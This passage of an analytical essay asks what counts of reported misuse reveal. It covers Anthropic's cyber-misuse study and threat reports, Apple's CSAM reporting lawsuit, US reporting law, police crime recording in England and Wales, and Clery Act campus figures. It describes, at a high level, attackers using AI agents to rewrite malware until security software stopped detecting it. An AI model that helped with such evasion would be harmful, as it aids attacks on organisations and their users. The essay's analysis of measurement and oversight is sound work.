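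It could also change which accounts enter the study. Guru and colleagues concede that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase". They don't estimate by how much, but the whole shift could be explained without any change in the mix of attackers if riskier ones became about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study relative to the others. There were 33.5 ÷ 66.5 ≈ 0.50 riskier accounts for every less risky one in the first half and 56.1 ÷ 43.9 ≈ 1.28 in the second, which is about 2.5 times the first ratio.

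An invented population of 10,000 malicious accounts in each half-year illustrates this:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier accounts that exist | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| Share of them that enters the study | 10% | 25.4% |
| Riskier accounts in the study | 335 | 851 |
| Less risky accounts that exist | 6,650 | 6,650 |
| Share of them that enters the study | 10% | 10% |
| Less risky accounts in the study | 665 | 665 |
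| Riskier share of the study | 33.5% | 56.1% |

The attackers in this table are equally dangerous in both halves, but Anthropic catches more of the dangerous ones in the second.

The shift could also have happened because the number of less risky accounts fell. With 335 riskier accounts in both halves, the number of less risky ones would have to fall from 665 to about 262. This could happen if Anthropic blocked simple attacks before the accounts had produced enough activity to analyse. Anthropic has introduced safeguards on its most capable models that block requests such as ransomware development as they arrive, though Guru and colleagues don't link these to the change in risk scores.

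They do argue that part of the change is real. Attackers seemed to be moving from preparation to live operations. In the second half, more people asked Claude for help inside networks they had already entered, including people with little or moderate skill. Requests related to account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a hacked system) rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the development of malware and other tools by 12%.

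A real change would look like that, but better detection of risky accounts would look much the same, because work inside a hacked network is typical of accounts with high scores. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from machine to machine within a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. If Anthropic became better at finding accounts like these, their techniques would become more common in the study too. The changes in technique and in risk scores come from the same 832 accounts, so they are not independent evidence.

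Attackers switching to Claude Code, whose interface adds points to the score, looks like a weaker explanation for the rise in scores. In the study, 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, and Guru and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, only Claude Code or only direct access. The grading of technical skill also doesn't seem to drive the ranking, since the order of the accounts hardly changed when the researchers removed it from the score.

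Some of the rise is probably real, because models became much better at this kind of work during the year and attackers had good reason to use them. But Anthropic selected the accounts it studied, so we would need evidence from outside the sample to conclude that the riskier share grew by a factor of 1.7 among attackers in general. The study's statement that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing also needs outside evidence, because the riskier share can rise while the number of attackers falls, for instance if most of the amateurs give up.

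Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by running its current detection tools over any conversations it still has from early 2025 and choosing accounts by the same rules in both halves. Random samples of all use would be better, because they don't depend on what the detectors flag.

Without a check like this, a repeat of the study could be more misleading than the original. Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers to catch more of the techniques associated with high scores. This is a sensible way to stop dangerous attackers, but it also means the next set of banned accounts will probably contain a larger share of high-risk ones, whether or not attackers have become more dangerous.

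### Threat reports as evidence

Threat reports avoid some of these problems because they describe individual operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and attempted weapons development. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples.

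One case involves a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used AI agents to check whether security software had recognised its malware. If it had, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until nothing detected it. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military.

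If the evidence is sound, a single case like this is enough to show that attackers can automate evading detection and that at least one group has done so. Outsiders can examine some of that evidence, because Microsoft had published its own analysis in July of one of the group's methods, hijacking hotel wifi systems to deliver malware. They can't check a total of 11.4 million bans in this way.

We can't tell from the case how many other groups do the same. Anthropic writes that an approach it first documented in November 2025, in which AI carries out most of an attack on its own, has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This means that Anthropic found at least one example in each class, but the approach may not be common in any of them. Similarly, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report, but Anthropic chose striking operations, and those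 in which AI does most of the work are more striking than those in which someone asks a chatbot to fix a script.

A large number within a single case can make misuse look more common than it is. One criminal in the September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys. That figure measures how much one person could do with automation, not how many people are doing it. In related cases, attackers stole keys that companies used to access AI services, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of malicious accounts might not include this activity, because the key belonged to a victim.

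Reports that a developer found nothing need the same caution. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. The safeguards may well have worked, but the report would also omit any attackers who avoided detection, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well Anthropic can detect them.

OpenAI's threat reports have the same strengths and limits. Its account of the campaign against Japan's prime minister is good evidence that a refusal may not end an operation, but it doesn't show how many refused users go elsewhere. To estimate that, OpenAI would have to follow up a representative group of refused users, and most of them, unlike the user in this case, never return with status reports to edit.

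Threat reports require investigators, so a developer that publishes none may have had no serious cases, or may have employed nobody to look for them.

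## Apple's 267 reports and companies that report none

A low count can get a company into trouble too. On 19 February 2026, West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Apple over CSAM on iCloud, its online storage service. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) compares Apple's 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023 with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In a statement about the suit, the West Virginia Attorney General called Apple's failure to use detection technology "a choice".

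McCuskey wants the court to make Apple install detection tools and pay damages. The suit is about stored photographs, not AI, but AI developers report to NCMEC under the same law. Outsiders face the same problem when an AI developer reports little or nothing.

### What the comparison shows

Apple's count is low at least partly because Apple doesn't search most of what people store with it. According to iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a ‘Safe Haven’ for CSAM*, Apple has scanned iCloud Mail but not stored photos or files. If so, we can learn very little from the 267 reports about stored photos, the main subject of the suit.

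The gap between Apple's and Meta's report counts, about 115,000 to one, still exaggerates the difference in effort. Fox News' *West Virginia sues Apple* points out that Meta and Google run massive social media platforms and Apple doesn't. When a picture spreads on Facebook, every upload can lead to a report, while the same picture kept in a private iCloud folder may lead to one at most.

Repeat reports seem to have made up a large part of NCMEC's 2023 total. The total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but according to Coffren, only 7 million of that drop remains after accounting for a new feature that lets companies bundle reports about viral material. Bundling therefore lowered the count by nearly 9 million without reducing the abuse itself.

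Amazon Photos is a closer match for iCloud because it also stores people's pictures. Amazon scans it, and the company's transparency report for 2025 lists 21,437 reported images from 3,069 accounts. The number of images is 80 times Apple's 2023 total of reports, while the number of accounts is about 11 times that total. Even the smaller ratio makes Apple's total look very low, since iCloud almost certainly has more users than Amazon Photos.

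McCuskey's better evidence is a 2020 text conversation in which Eric Friedman, an Apple executive in charge of fraud prevention, called the company's service "the greatest platform for distributing child porn". He added that Apple had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say". The first remark was one executive's opinion in a private chat, though McCuskey presents it as Apple's description of itself. If Apple had chosen not to know, Friedman couldn't have measured how much CSAM it held or compared it with other platforms. The second remark is stronger evidence, because he was in a good position to know what Apple had decided about searching.

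Apple's count fell only slightly in 2024, to 250, according to The Blaze's *Your kids' iPhones may be the most dangerous things they own*, an opinion column that criticises the company. We would expect a total this stable if Apple kept searching the same small part of its services.

### Apple's privacy defence

Apple once planned to search photos as well. In August 2021 it announced a system that would check them on the user's phone before they went to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo's fingerprint with those of known abuse images and attach an encrypted record of the result. Apple would be able to read the records of matching photos only after an account had 30 matches. Its staff would then check the pictures before disabling the account and reporting it to NCMEC.

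The threshold of 30, which the complaint criticises as too cautious, was meant to keep accounts from being wrongly flagged. By the complaint's own estimate, Apple's matching could be wrong for up to one photo in 100,000, or up to 10,000 in every billion. Apple estimated that, with the threshold, the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Amazon went to the opposite extreme when it scanned its training data, using loose matching and no human check.

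The threshold would also have kept Apple's count down. Apple would not have reported somebody with 29 known images, or somebody with thousands of images that weren't yet on any list. So even if Apple had gone ahead, its total would not have been comparable with Google's.

Privacy groups objected that governments would demand searches for other kinds of content once the system existed. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022. Its director of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, defended the decision in a letter to a child safety group, writing that scanning everyone's stored data "would create new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit", and that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

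McCuskey replies that Apple promised in 2021 to refuse such demands from governments. He also points out that since 2024 Apple has used similar technology to help people find landmarks in their photos. The landmark feature is a weak comparison, because it doesn't report anybody to the authorities. The promise is a better argument, though Apple could hardly guarantee it would win if a government wrote such a demand into law.

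Encryption explains only part of Apple's low count. Apple can't read iMessages because they are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient can unlock them. But it holds the keys to most photos in iCloud, except those of users who have turned on an optional setting introduced in December 2022. Apple has decided not to search the photos it has keys to, although it could.

We can't tell from the count whether that decision is right. We would need to know how much abuse a search would stop and how much it would harm everybody else's privacy.

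### The case so far

No court has yet ruled on West Virginia's central argument. Apple moved the case to federal court on 1 April, according to Legal Newsline. Apple argued that it was entitled to a federal court because it was helping federal officers do their work by reporting CSAM to NCMEC. On 7 July, Judge Robert Chambers disagreed and sent the case back to Mason County. He explains in the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that obeying a reporting law is not the same as acting for the government. Apple has filed notice that it will appeal, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, which still cites the count from 2023.

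A similar private suit failed a week later. Two plaintiffs who go by "Amy" and "Jessica" had sued Apple in California on behalf of 2,680 people and estimated damages at up to $32.8 billion, Novak Jones reported for Reuters. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case under Section 230, a federal law that protects online companies from liability for what their users post. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) says the plaintiffs can't refile the case but may still appeal.

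Wise was unhappy with the result. She wrote that no law obliges companies to look for CSAM, and that lawmakers must require it if they want it done. Goldman (2026) argues in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* that she gave too little weight to encryption, because a tool that searches private files could also help governments control people. He also notes that Apple didn't break its duty to report if it never identified any CSAM. Wise's ruling doesn't bind a state court in West Virginia, but Apple will presumably raise the same defence there.

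### A duty to report without a duty to search

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires companies to report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it, but doesn't require them to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for one. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. Fines for repeat offences can reach $1 million.

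Suppose two large photo services each have 1,000 accounts that contain known abuse images. One scans its users' photos and finds 800 of these accounts. It has to report all 800 and keep the reported material secure for a year. It also needs people to check the matches, and newspapers may publish its count. If it knowingly left ten of the 800 unreported, it could face a fine. The other service doesn't scan, so it finds none of its accounts. It can leave all 1,000 unreported without breaking this law, and it takes on none of this work or risk.

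The law therefore gives companies an incentive not to look for abuse. Meta and Google search anyway. They may want to keep abusers off their services, or fear what customers and legislators would think if they didn't search. But a company that cares about neither saves money by not looking. Laws that require AI developers to report other kinds of incident will have the same weakness if they cover only the incidents a developer knows about.

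Congress left out a duty to search because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Chambers notes that the police need a warrant to open private files in cloud storage. A company that searches its own service by choice doesn't need one. Ordering companies to search could make some offenders harder to convict, because defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and that courts should throw out whatever they found without a warrant.

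### How a wider duty raises the count

In May 2024, the REPORT Act extended the duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement (contacting a child over the internet to abuse them), but it did not close this gap. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than 12 times as many, according to NCMEC.

The timing also suggests that the Act caused most of the rise. NCMEC received 5,976 trafficking reports in the first half of 2024, when the Act was law for less than two months, and 62,891 in the first half of 2025. Trafficking itself is unlikely to have grown tenfold in a year.

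If trafficking on these platforms had stayed the same and companies had been equally good at finding it, the 2023 count would have contained only 8% of the cases that companies report under the new rule. The real figure could be higher or lower, because trafficking may have increased, companies may have started to search for it once they had to report it, and some may file doubtful cases to be safe.

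Many of the new reports seem poor. NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's 2025 reports on enticement and trafficking, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the police could not pursue many of them. NCMEC found similar problems with more than 143,900 enticement reports from Snapchat. NCMEC may be right that its trafficking figures are now more realistic, since the old ones left out whatever companies chose not to send. But we can't assume each of the 105,877 reports concerns a trafficked child.

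While trafficking reports rose, total CyberTipline reports fell, which also worried legislators. In April 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had introduced the REPORT Act, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Discord and X about the decline in their reports, which she called "both puzzling and deeply troubling" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online*, 2025). Bundling may explain part of the decline at these companies. Coffren attributes the remaining national drop of 7 million reports to a handful of platforms that reported less and to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which stops companies from seeing what users send.

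Senators have cited a rise in AI-related reports as evidence of more abuse, and a fall in reports from big platforms as evidence of less effort. Both readings can be correct, but a company can expect criticism whether its count rises or falls.

### What a zero means

Most companies registered with NCMEC, about 1,700, reported nothing in 2025. Only 78 companies use NCMEC's shared list of known abuse images, though others may get such lists elsewhere.

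How much we can learn from a zero depends on how likely the company was to find and report each case. Call this chance d, and suppose the company has n cases. If it detects each one independently of the others, the chance that it reports none is

P(0) = (1 − d)^n

If a company has 50 cases and a 1% chance of detecting each, the probability that it reports none is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the chance of detecting each is 20%, that probability is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, so we could be almost certain that a company reporting zero had fewer than 50 cases.

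The same formula shows how many cases a company could plausibly have and still report none. The last column below gives the number at which the chance of reporting none falls below 5%.

| Chance of reporting each case | Chance of a zero with 50 cases | Cases needed to make a zero less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 20% | 1 in 70,000 | 14 |

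When d is small, the last column is roughly 3 divided by d. A company that doesn't search and gets no complaints from users belongs in the top row, where zero reports are compatible with any amount of misuse.

The chance of a zero depends heavily on whether detections are independent. Suppose all 50 cases happen in one product, and there is a 20% chance that the company monitors that product. If its monitoring catches everything, each case still has a 20% chance of detection. But the company will find either all 50 or none, so the chance of a zero is 80% instead of 1 in 70,000. Similarly, a company that uses only hash matching will miss every case if all the images are new. To rely on a zero, a regulator therefore needs to know what the company monitors and what its tools can detect, as well as an average detection rate.

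A zero can come about in several ways, and outsiders need different information to recognise each of them.

| Reason for the zero | Example | What would help an outsider recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| There is little misuse | An accounting program that doesn't accept images | Tests showing that the company would have found cases |
| The company doesn't search | Most photos in iCloud | A statement of what the company scans |
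| The company can't see the content | Encrypted messages, or an AI model that people run on their own computers | The design of the product |
| The company finds cases but doesn't file them | Trafficking cases that platforms kept to themselves before the REPORT Act | Internal records, or an audit |

A company can have more than one reason for reporting little. Apple can't read iMessages and doesn't search most photos, but readers couldn't tell from its count alone whether it was unable to look, unwilling to, or both. Similarly, when an American college reports no sexual offences on campus, readers can't tell why from the number alone.

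A service with end-to-end encryption can still report suspected CSAM. WhatsApp, which is also end-to-end encrypted, reported nearly 1.4 million suspected cases in 2023, according to Engadget's *Apple accused of underreporting suspected CSAM on its platforms*. Encrypted services can check unencrypted content, such as profile pictures, and can act when recipients report messages. McCuskey's complaint says Apple makes user reporting difficult in the United States, because iMessage and iCloud have no built-in way to report CSAM. Users can email a general abuse address. In Australia, Apple has added a feature that lets children report nude pictures with a few taps.

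Developers have even less information about misuse of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. They can't see the prompts or the pictures, and they can't close anyone's account. Stability AI's count of fewer than 30 reports for early 2025 doesn't measure what people do with copies of Stable Diffusion on their own machines. If a developer stopped running its model as an online service and released it for download instead, its count could fall close to zero while misuse increased.

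Cases that a company finds but doesn't report are the hardest for outsiders to notice. One example is OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account to the police. Not reporting a case isn't necessarily dishonest, because the company may sincerely believe it falls below its reporting threshold.

A regulator can avoid some of this guesswork by asking companies what they search for, as Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, does. In February 2026 it reported that Apple was still not using technology to detect newly created CSAM, according to MLex's *Apple still failing to address child sexual abuse risks, Australian watchdog says* (2026). This finding is more useful for interpreting Apple's 267 reports than the comparison with Meta is.

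### Checking a low count from outside

Another way to test a low count is to check whether other people keep finding cases that the company doesn't report. NCMEC made this comparison, using reports from the public, when it complained about Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. The complaint was about sadistic online exploitation, in which groups force children to hurt themselves or others. Roblox sent more than 65,000 reports of all kinds in 2025, so a gap in one of the most serious categories wasn't visible in its total.

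The British charity NSPCC made a similar comparison for Apple, using freedom of information requests to police forces in England and Wales. The forces had recorded 337 child abuse image offences involving Apple's services between April 2022 and March 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple accused of vastly undercounting child sex abuse images*. Apple made 267 reports worldwide in 2023. If the two periods were comparable and each report concerned one offence, Apple would have missed at least 70 of these offences, even if all its reports concerned England and Wales.

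The NSPCC's figure is good evidence that Apple misses cases, but it doesn't show how many. The NSPCC's and Apple's figures cover periods that overlap by only three months, and one counts police offences while the other counts reports to NCMEC. One investigation may produce several offences. The police also find only some of the abuse, and whether they record Apple's involvement may depend on which devices they examine. So 337 is closer to a minimum for two countries than to an estimate of the total.

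Reports from the public can also be skewed. A well-known platform may attract more of them after a television programme about it, and several relatives may report the same incident. NCMEC also describes Roblox as a place where offenders meet and recruit children. If an offender then moves the conversation to another app, a parent may reasonably name Roblox in a report even though Roblox never saw the abuse. NCMEC's comparison is a good reason to investigate Roblox, but it doesn't prove that the company missed abuse it could have detected.

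When a company does search, comparing its own findings with outside reports can count in its favour. In the year covered by Amazon's transparency report, hotlines such as NCMEC sent the company 676 notices of possible CSAM, and Amazon confirmed 595 of them, from 133 accounts. Its own scan of Amazon Photos led to reports on 3,069 accounts, about 23 times as many. This suggests that Amazon doesn't depend on outsiders to find abuse. It is weaker evidence that Amazon finds most of the abuse, because hotlines can rarely see private photo folders, and both could miss the same images.

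Outside checks work worst when nobody else witnesses the misuse, which is often the case with AI. A child threatened on Roblox can tell a parent, but a user who asks a chatbot to write an abusive story or plan an attack is talking only to the developer's software. Outsiders may learn of it only if the user later harms somebody and the police examine the user's accounts.

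## Crime statistics: police records, victim surveys and campuses that report zero

Criminologists have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI regulators have. They use the term *dark figure* for offences that never enter an official count. No single record contains them, so criminologists estimate their number by comparing sources that miss different offences, mainly police records and surveys that ask people which crimes they have suffered.

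### What a crime rate measures

In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics*, the sociologists Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) argued that organisations produce crime rates, and that researchers should explain a rate by what those organisations do. Police officers decide whom to stop and which complaints to record. Prosecutors drop weak cases and reduce charges in plea deals. A town's crime rate can change because any of these habits changed, even if its residents behave as before.

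On this view, Amazon's 1.1 million reports were a perfectly good statistic about the settings of Amazon's scanner, though not about offenders.

Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, suggested how people can still learn about crime from crime figures, which the argument would rule out if taken to its limit. They described a dispute between "realists", who wanted figures to capture as much real crime as possible, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only in terms of society's organised response to it. They advised asking which offences a new source tends to reveal, and worrying less about how many. They applied this to victim surveys too, because the people who run a survey also decide what to ask and how to classify the answers.

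The same question applies to AI developers' tools. When a developer introduces hash matching, its count gets closer to the true total. But hash matching finds only known images, so the mix of cases in the count may become less like the mix on the service.

### Police records and the crime survey in England and Wales

England and Wales have had a national victim survey since 1981, now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales. It covers up to 35,000 households a year and asks victims whether they told the police. Statisticians can compare the number of crimes victims say they reported with the number of crimes of the same kinds that the police recorded. If the police recorded every crime people reported, the two numbers would roughly match.

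They rarely have. The figures below come from HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces.

| Period | Police records as a share of comparable crimes that victims say they reported | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1999 | 50–60% | Officers had wide discretion over what to record |
| 2004 | Over 90% | A national recording standard had come in, with regular audits |
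| 2012/13 | About 70% | The audits had ended in 2007 |
| 2013/14 | About 81% | Parliament and HMIC were investigating police records |

The standard, introduced in 2002, required officers to record a crime if the victim's account made it more likely than not that one had occurred, whatever the officer thought of the evidence. From 2003 to 2007 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked whether they complied. HMIC thinks the end of these audits probably contributed to the later decline, when forces were under pressure to meet crime-reduction targets.

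Suppose victims report 100,000 comparable crimes every year. A force that records 55% of them publishes a figure of 55,000. If it improves to 90%, its recorded crime rises by 64%, and if it then drops to 70%, recorded crime falls by 22%. A chief constable could be blamed for the rise and credited with the fall even though crime had not changed. The survey also found that crime had fallen over these years, so the decline was real, but the police figures exaggerated it.

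In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime data. Three months later a parliamentary committee concluded that targets had given the police incentives to misrecord crime.

### The 2014 inspection

HMIC visited all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Its auditors took a sample of reports from the year to October 2013, listened to calls, decided whether the rules required a crime record, and checked whether the police had made one. The national sample contained 6,880 crimes that the police should have recorded. From this, HMIC estimated that the police recorded 81% of reported crimes, give or take two percentage points, and missed more than 800,000 a year.

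The rate depended heavily on the offence. The last column below shows how much recorded crime would have risen if police had recorded every crime reported to them, with no change in offending or victim reporting.

| Offence | Share of reported crimes that police recorded | Rise if police had recorded them all |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 67% | 49% |
| Sexual offences | 74% | 35% |
| Criminal damage | 86% | 16% |
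| Burglary | 89% | 12% |
| All crime | 81% | 23% |

Recording rates also depended on where the victim's report went. Specialist centres that record crimes directly over the phone recorded 98% of the crimes they should have. Ordinary call centres, which log an incident and often leave the officer who attends to decide whether to record a crime, recorded 81%. The lowest rate, 55%, was for reports held on separate computer systems, which specialist units often used for cases involving vulnerable children and adults.

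Police also cancelled crime records that were correct. HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancellations of reported rapes, robberies and violent crimes and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape.

HMIC found little hard evidence of deliberate manipulation, though several forces accepted that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past. It mostly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. One inspector was at a police station's front counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, phone and £40. The clerk told her he couldn't record a crime without the phone's serial number. No such rule exists, and the clerk ignored the bag and the money. A large undercount can come from many small mistakes like this one, so a regulator who finds that a developer underreports misuse shouldn't assume the developer is hiding it.

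Ranking AI developers by the misuse they report can mislead in the same way as ranking police forces by the crime they record. Of the sampled crimes reported through call centres, West Midlands Police had recorded 328 out of 332, and Greater Manchester Police 265 out of 388. HMIC cautions that its samples are too small for reliable comparisons between forces. But if these rates were right and each force received 100,000 reports of crime, West Midlands would publish about 98,800 crimes and Greater Manchester about 68,300. Greater Manchester would appear safer because it had failed to record almost a third of the crimes reported to it.

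The inspection could measure only what happened to crimes that somebody had reported. Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?* points out that, according to the crime survey, there were ten times as many sexual offences as the police had on record. Combining this with HMIC's rate of 74% gives a rough idea of where cases were lost. If records contained 10% of all offences, and police recorded 74% of those they heard about, then they heard about

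10% ÷ 74% ≈ 13.5%

of them. Perfect recording would have raised the share of offences in police records only from 10% to 13.5%. The survey and the police don't cover exactly the same offences and victims, so the numbers are approximate, but most of the dark figure clearly consisted of offences that nobody reported.

Auditors could likewise find that an AI developer reports every case its software flags, and still not know how much misuse the software misses.

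### Recorded crime after the inspection

Once forces improved their recording, the figures rose, as we would expect from the table. In the year to March 2015, police in England and Wales recorded 23% more violence than the year before and 37% more sexual offences. Better recording could explain the whole rise in violence but hardly the whole rise in sexual offences, because forces would have had to go from 74% to near-perfect recording within a year. More victims had probably come forward as well.

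Ashmore reports in *Police recorded crime rises 13%* that the increases continued in the year to June 2017, when recorded violent crime rose by 19% and all recorded crime by 13%, to 5.2 million offences. The survey, meanwhile, suggested that crime was falling. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes both sets of figures, attributed some of the rise to better recording, but John Flatley, one of its statisticians, said that some of it was real. Better recording alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the rise in violence. Rises of 23% and 19% compound to 46%, which is already close to the 49% that perfect recording could have added, and recorded violence also rose in the years between. The rest must have come from more violence, more willingness to report it or changes in what police count as violence.

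By the early 2020s, inspectors estimated that police forces were recording more than nine in ten reported crimes. But the police figures have still not regained the quality mark that the Statistics Authority withdrew more than twelve years ago. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), published in July, describes the survey estimates as "accredited official statistics" and the police figures, including those from forces that record crime well, only as "official statistics".

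The survey can still be wrong despite its accreditation. Three weeks after publishing the July bulletin, ONS corrected its estimates of repeated harassment because it had derived them incorrectly. The survey also leaves out crimes against businesses and people who don't live in households, such as the homeless. The main survey excludes children under 16, few of whom would tell an interviewer about abuse at home. ONS has been developing a separate online survey that asks people aged 16 to 25 about abuse in childhood. It should reach some victims whom police never heard from, though they will be describing what happened years earlier.

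### Drugs, bodies and burglaries

Some crime figures deserve more trust than others even when the police follow every rule, because offences come to their attention in different ways.

People rarely report their own cannabis possession. Police find it mostly by searching people, so the number of recorded offences depends on the number of searches. If one search in ten finds drugs, 1,000 searches produce 100 offences. Doubling the searches might produce somewhat fewer than 200, because officers would probably start searching less suspicious people. A rise in recorded possession is therefore poor evidence that more people use drugs. The crime survey measures drug use by asking people about their own, although heavy users may be hard to reach or unwilling to answer.

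Homicide is harder to undercount than most crimes because a killing usually leaves a body, or at least a missing person whom somebody looks for. Doctors and coroners also record deaths separately from the police, so a force would find it hard to leave many killings out. This safeguard failed in the case of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades and signed many of the death certificates himself. Police recorded more than 170 of these murders in 2002/03, after a public inquiry had identified them, so that year's homicide figure jumped even though the victims had died long before.

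Most other crimes fall between these two. A burgled family notices the broken window and may need a police report for an insurance claim. A sexual assault victim also knows about the crime but may fear that nobody will believe her or that the attacker will retaliate, and there may be no other witness.

A count is more reliable when the agency doing the counting doesn't have to search for cases. A victim may know about the offence and have a reason to report it, the offence may leave evidence as hard to hide as a body, or an independent witness such as a hospital may keep its own records. Without any of these, the count mostly depends on how hard anyone searches. In this respect, most chatbot misuse is more like drug possession, which police find mainly by searching, than burglary, which victims can report.

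### American campuses that report no rapes

In 1986 a fellow student raped and murdered Jeanne Clery in a hall of residence at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. Four years later Congress passed the law now called the Clery Act, which requires colleges in federal student aid programmes to publish statistics on murder, sexual assault, robbery, burglary and other crimes on campus. Van Vliet (2020), in *The Clery Act*, describes it as a consumer protection law. Students can use the figures to compare colleges, so a college that counts honestly may lose applicants to one that makes little effort to find out about crimes.

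The American Association of University Women (AAUW), which campaigns for equal treatment of women in education, found that 89% of about 11,000 college campuses reported no rapes in 2015 (*89 Percent of Colleges Reported Zero Incidents of Rape in 2015*, 2017). Among main campuses with at least 250 students, the share was 73%. The year before, the two shares were 91% and 76% (Women in Academia Report, *AAUW Analysis Finds College Women May Not Be Comfortable Reporting Rapes*, 2015).

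People drew opposite conclusions from these zeros. PJ Media's *Clery Act Data Demolishes Campus Sexual Assault Narrative* (2017) argues that they refute surveys in which one in five women experience sexual assault at college. The article multiplies 12.7 million female students by 20%, assumes that 35% of victims report the assault, and arrives at 889,000 reports, far too many for colleges to overlook. But the one in five covers a woman's whole time at college, so over four years the same assumptions give about 222,000 reports a year. The surveys also include attempts and assaults other than rape, while AAUW's zeros are about rape alone, and colleges don't have to count an assault in a student's flat across town. We should therefore expect far fewer than 889,000 rapes in the Clery figures, and the zeros don't refute the surveys.

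Many campuses are small enough that a zero is unremarkable, so AAUW's Lisa Maatz went too far in the other direction when she told Time that the zeros "really tell us" that students don't feel comfortable making formal reports. If a campus has 125 women and 5% of them experience some form of sexual assault each year, which is one in five over four years, there will be about six assaults a year. If victims report a fifth of these to anybody, that makes roughly one report a year, and it may well concern an assault off campus or one that wasn't rape. At a university with 10,000 women, the same assumptions give about 100 reports a year, so a zero would be very hard to believe.

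An AAUW spokesperson told the Durango Herald that the 2014 analysis had counted some colleges as reporting no rapes when their figures were probably just late. Counts of AI developers with no reported misuse should likewise separate developers that reported zero from those that didn't report.

AAUW makes a better argument when it points out that campuses that report one kind of sexual violence often report others too. It takes this as a sign that some colleges have built systems that encourage reports and others haven't. That may be right, but a large campus with many residents will also have more incidents of every kind, so the comparison would be more convincing among colleges of similar size.

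Subotnik (2018), in *Measuring Sexual Assault on Campus*, suggests that the low figures may be good news. The national Clery rate for 2013 was about 3 sexual assaults per 10,000 people, or 1/174 of the yearly rate that the one-in-five figure implies. Subotnik doubts that universities could hide so many cases, since a misleading report can cost them federal funding and too many employees would know. These are fair reasons to doubt a large conspiracy, but a count can be low without one because staff can't count an assault that the victim never mentioned to them.

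Subotnik makes a stronger point when he notes how much the surveys disagree. A national crime survey found that 0.44% of college women were victims of rape, attempted rape or other sexual assault in 2013, while a federal study of sexual violence on campus found that 10.3% experienced a completed sexual assault in 2014–15, a figure 23 times as high. This is the selection that Biderman and Reiss warned about, since people may answer a survey about crime differently from one about unwanted sexual contact. Even the lower figure is about 15 times the Clery rate.

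### What happened when auditors arrived

Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used federal audits to test whether colleges themselves were undercounting assaults. The Department of Education sometimes audits a college's crime statistics, starting with a visit of a few days and continuing for a year or more. Yung reasoned that if a college reports more assaults during an audit than before or after it, it is probably leaving some out the rest of the time.

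His 2015 study, *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault*, covered universities with on-campus housing and at least 10,000 students, 31 of which the Department had audited between 2001 and 2012. PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention* (2015) summarises the results. Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44% during audits, then fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before the audits. Reports of burglary, robbery and aggravated assault showed no statistically significant change, and sexual assaults in local police records showed no similar rise.

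Colleges that had paid fines, which at the time could reach $35,000 per violation, went back to reporting their old numbers like the rest, according to the American Psychological Association's *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds* (2015).

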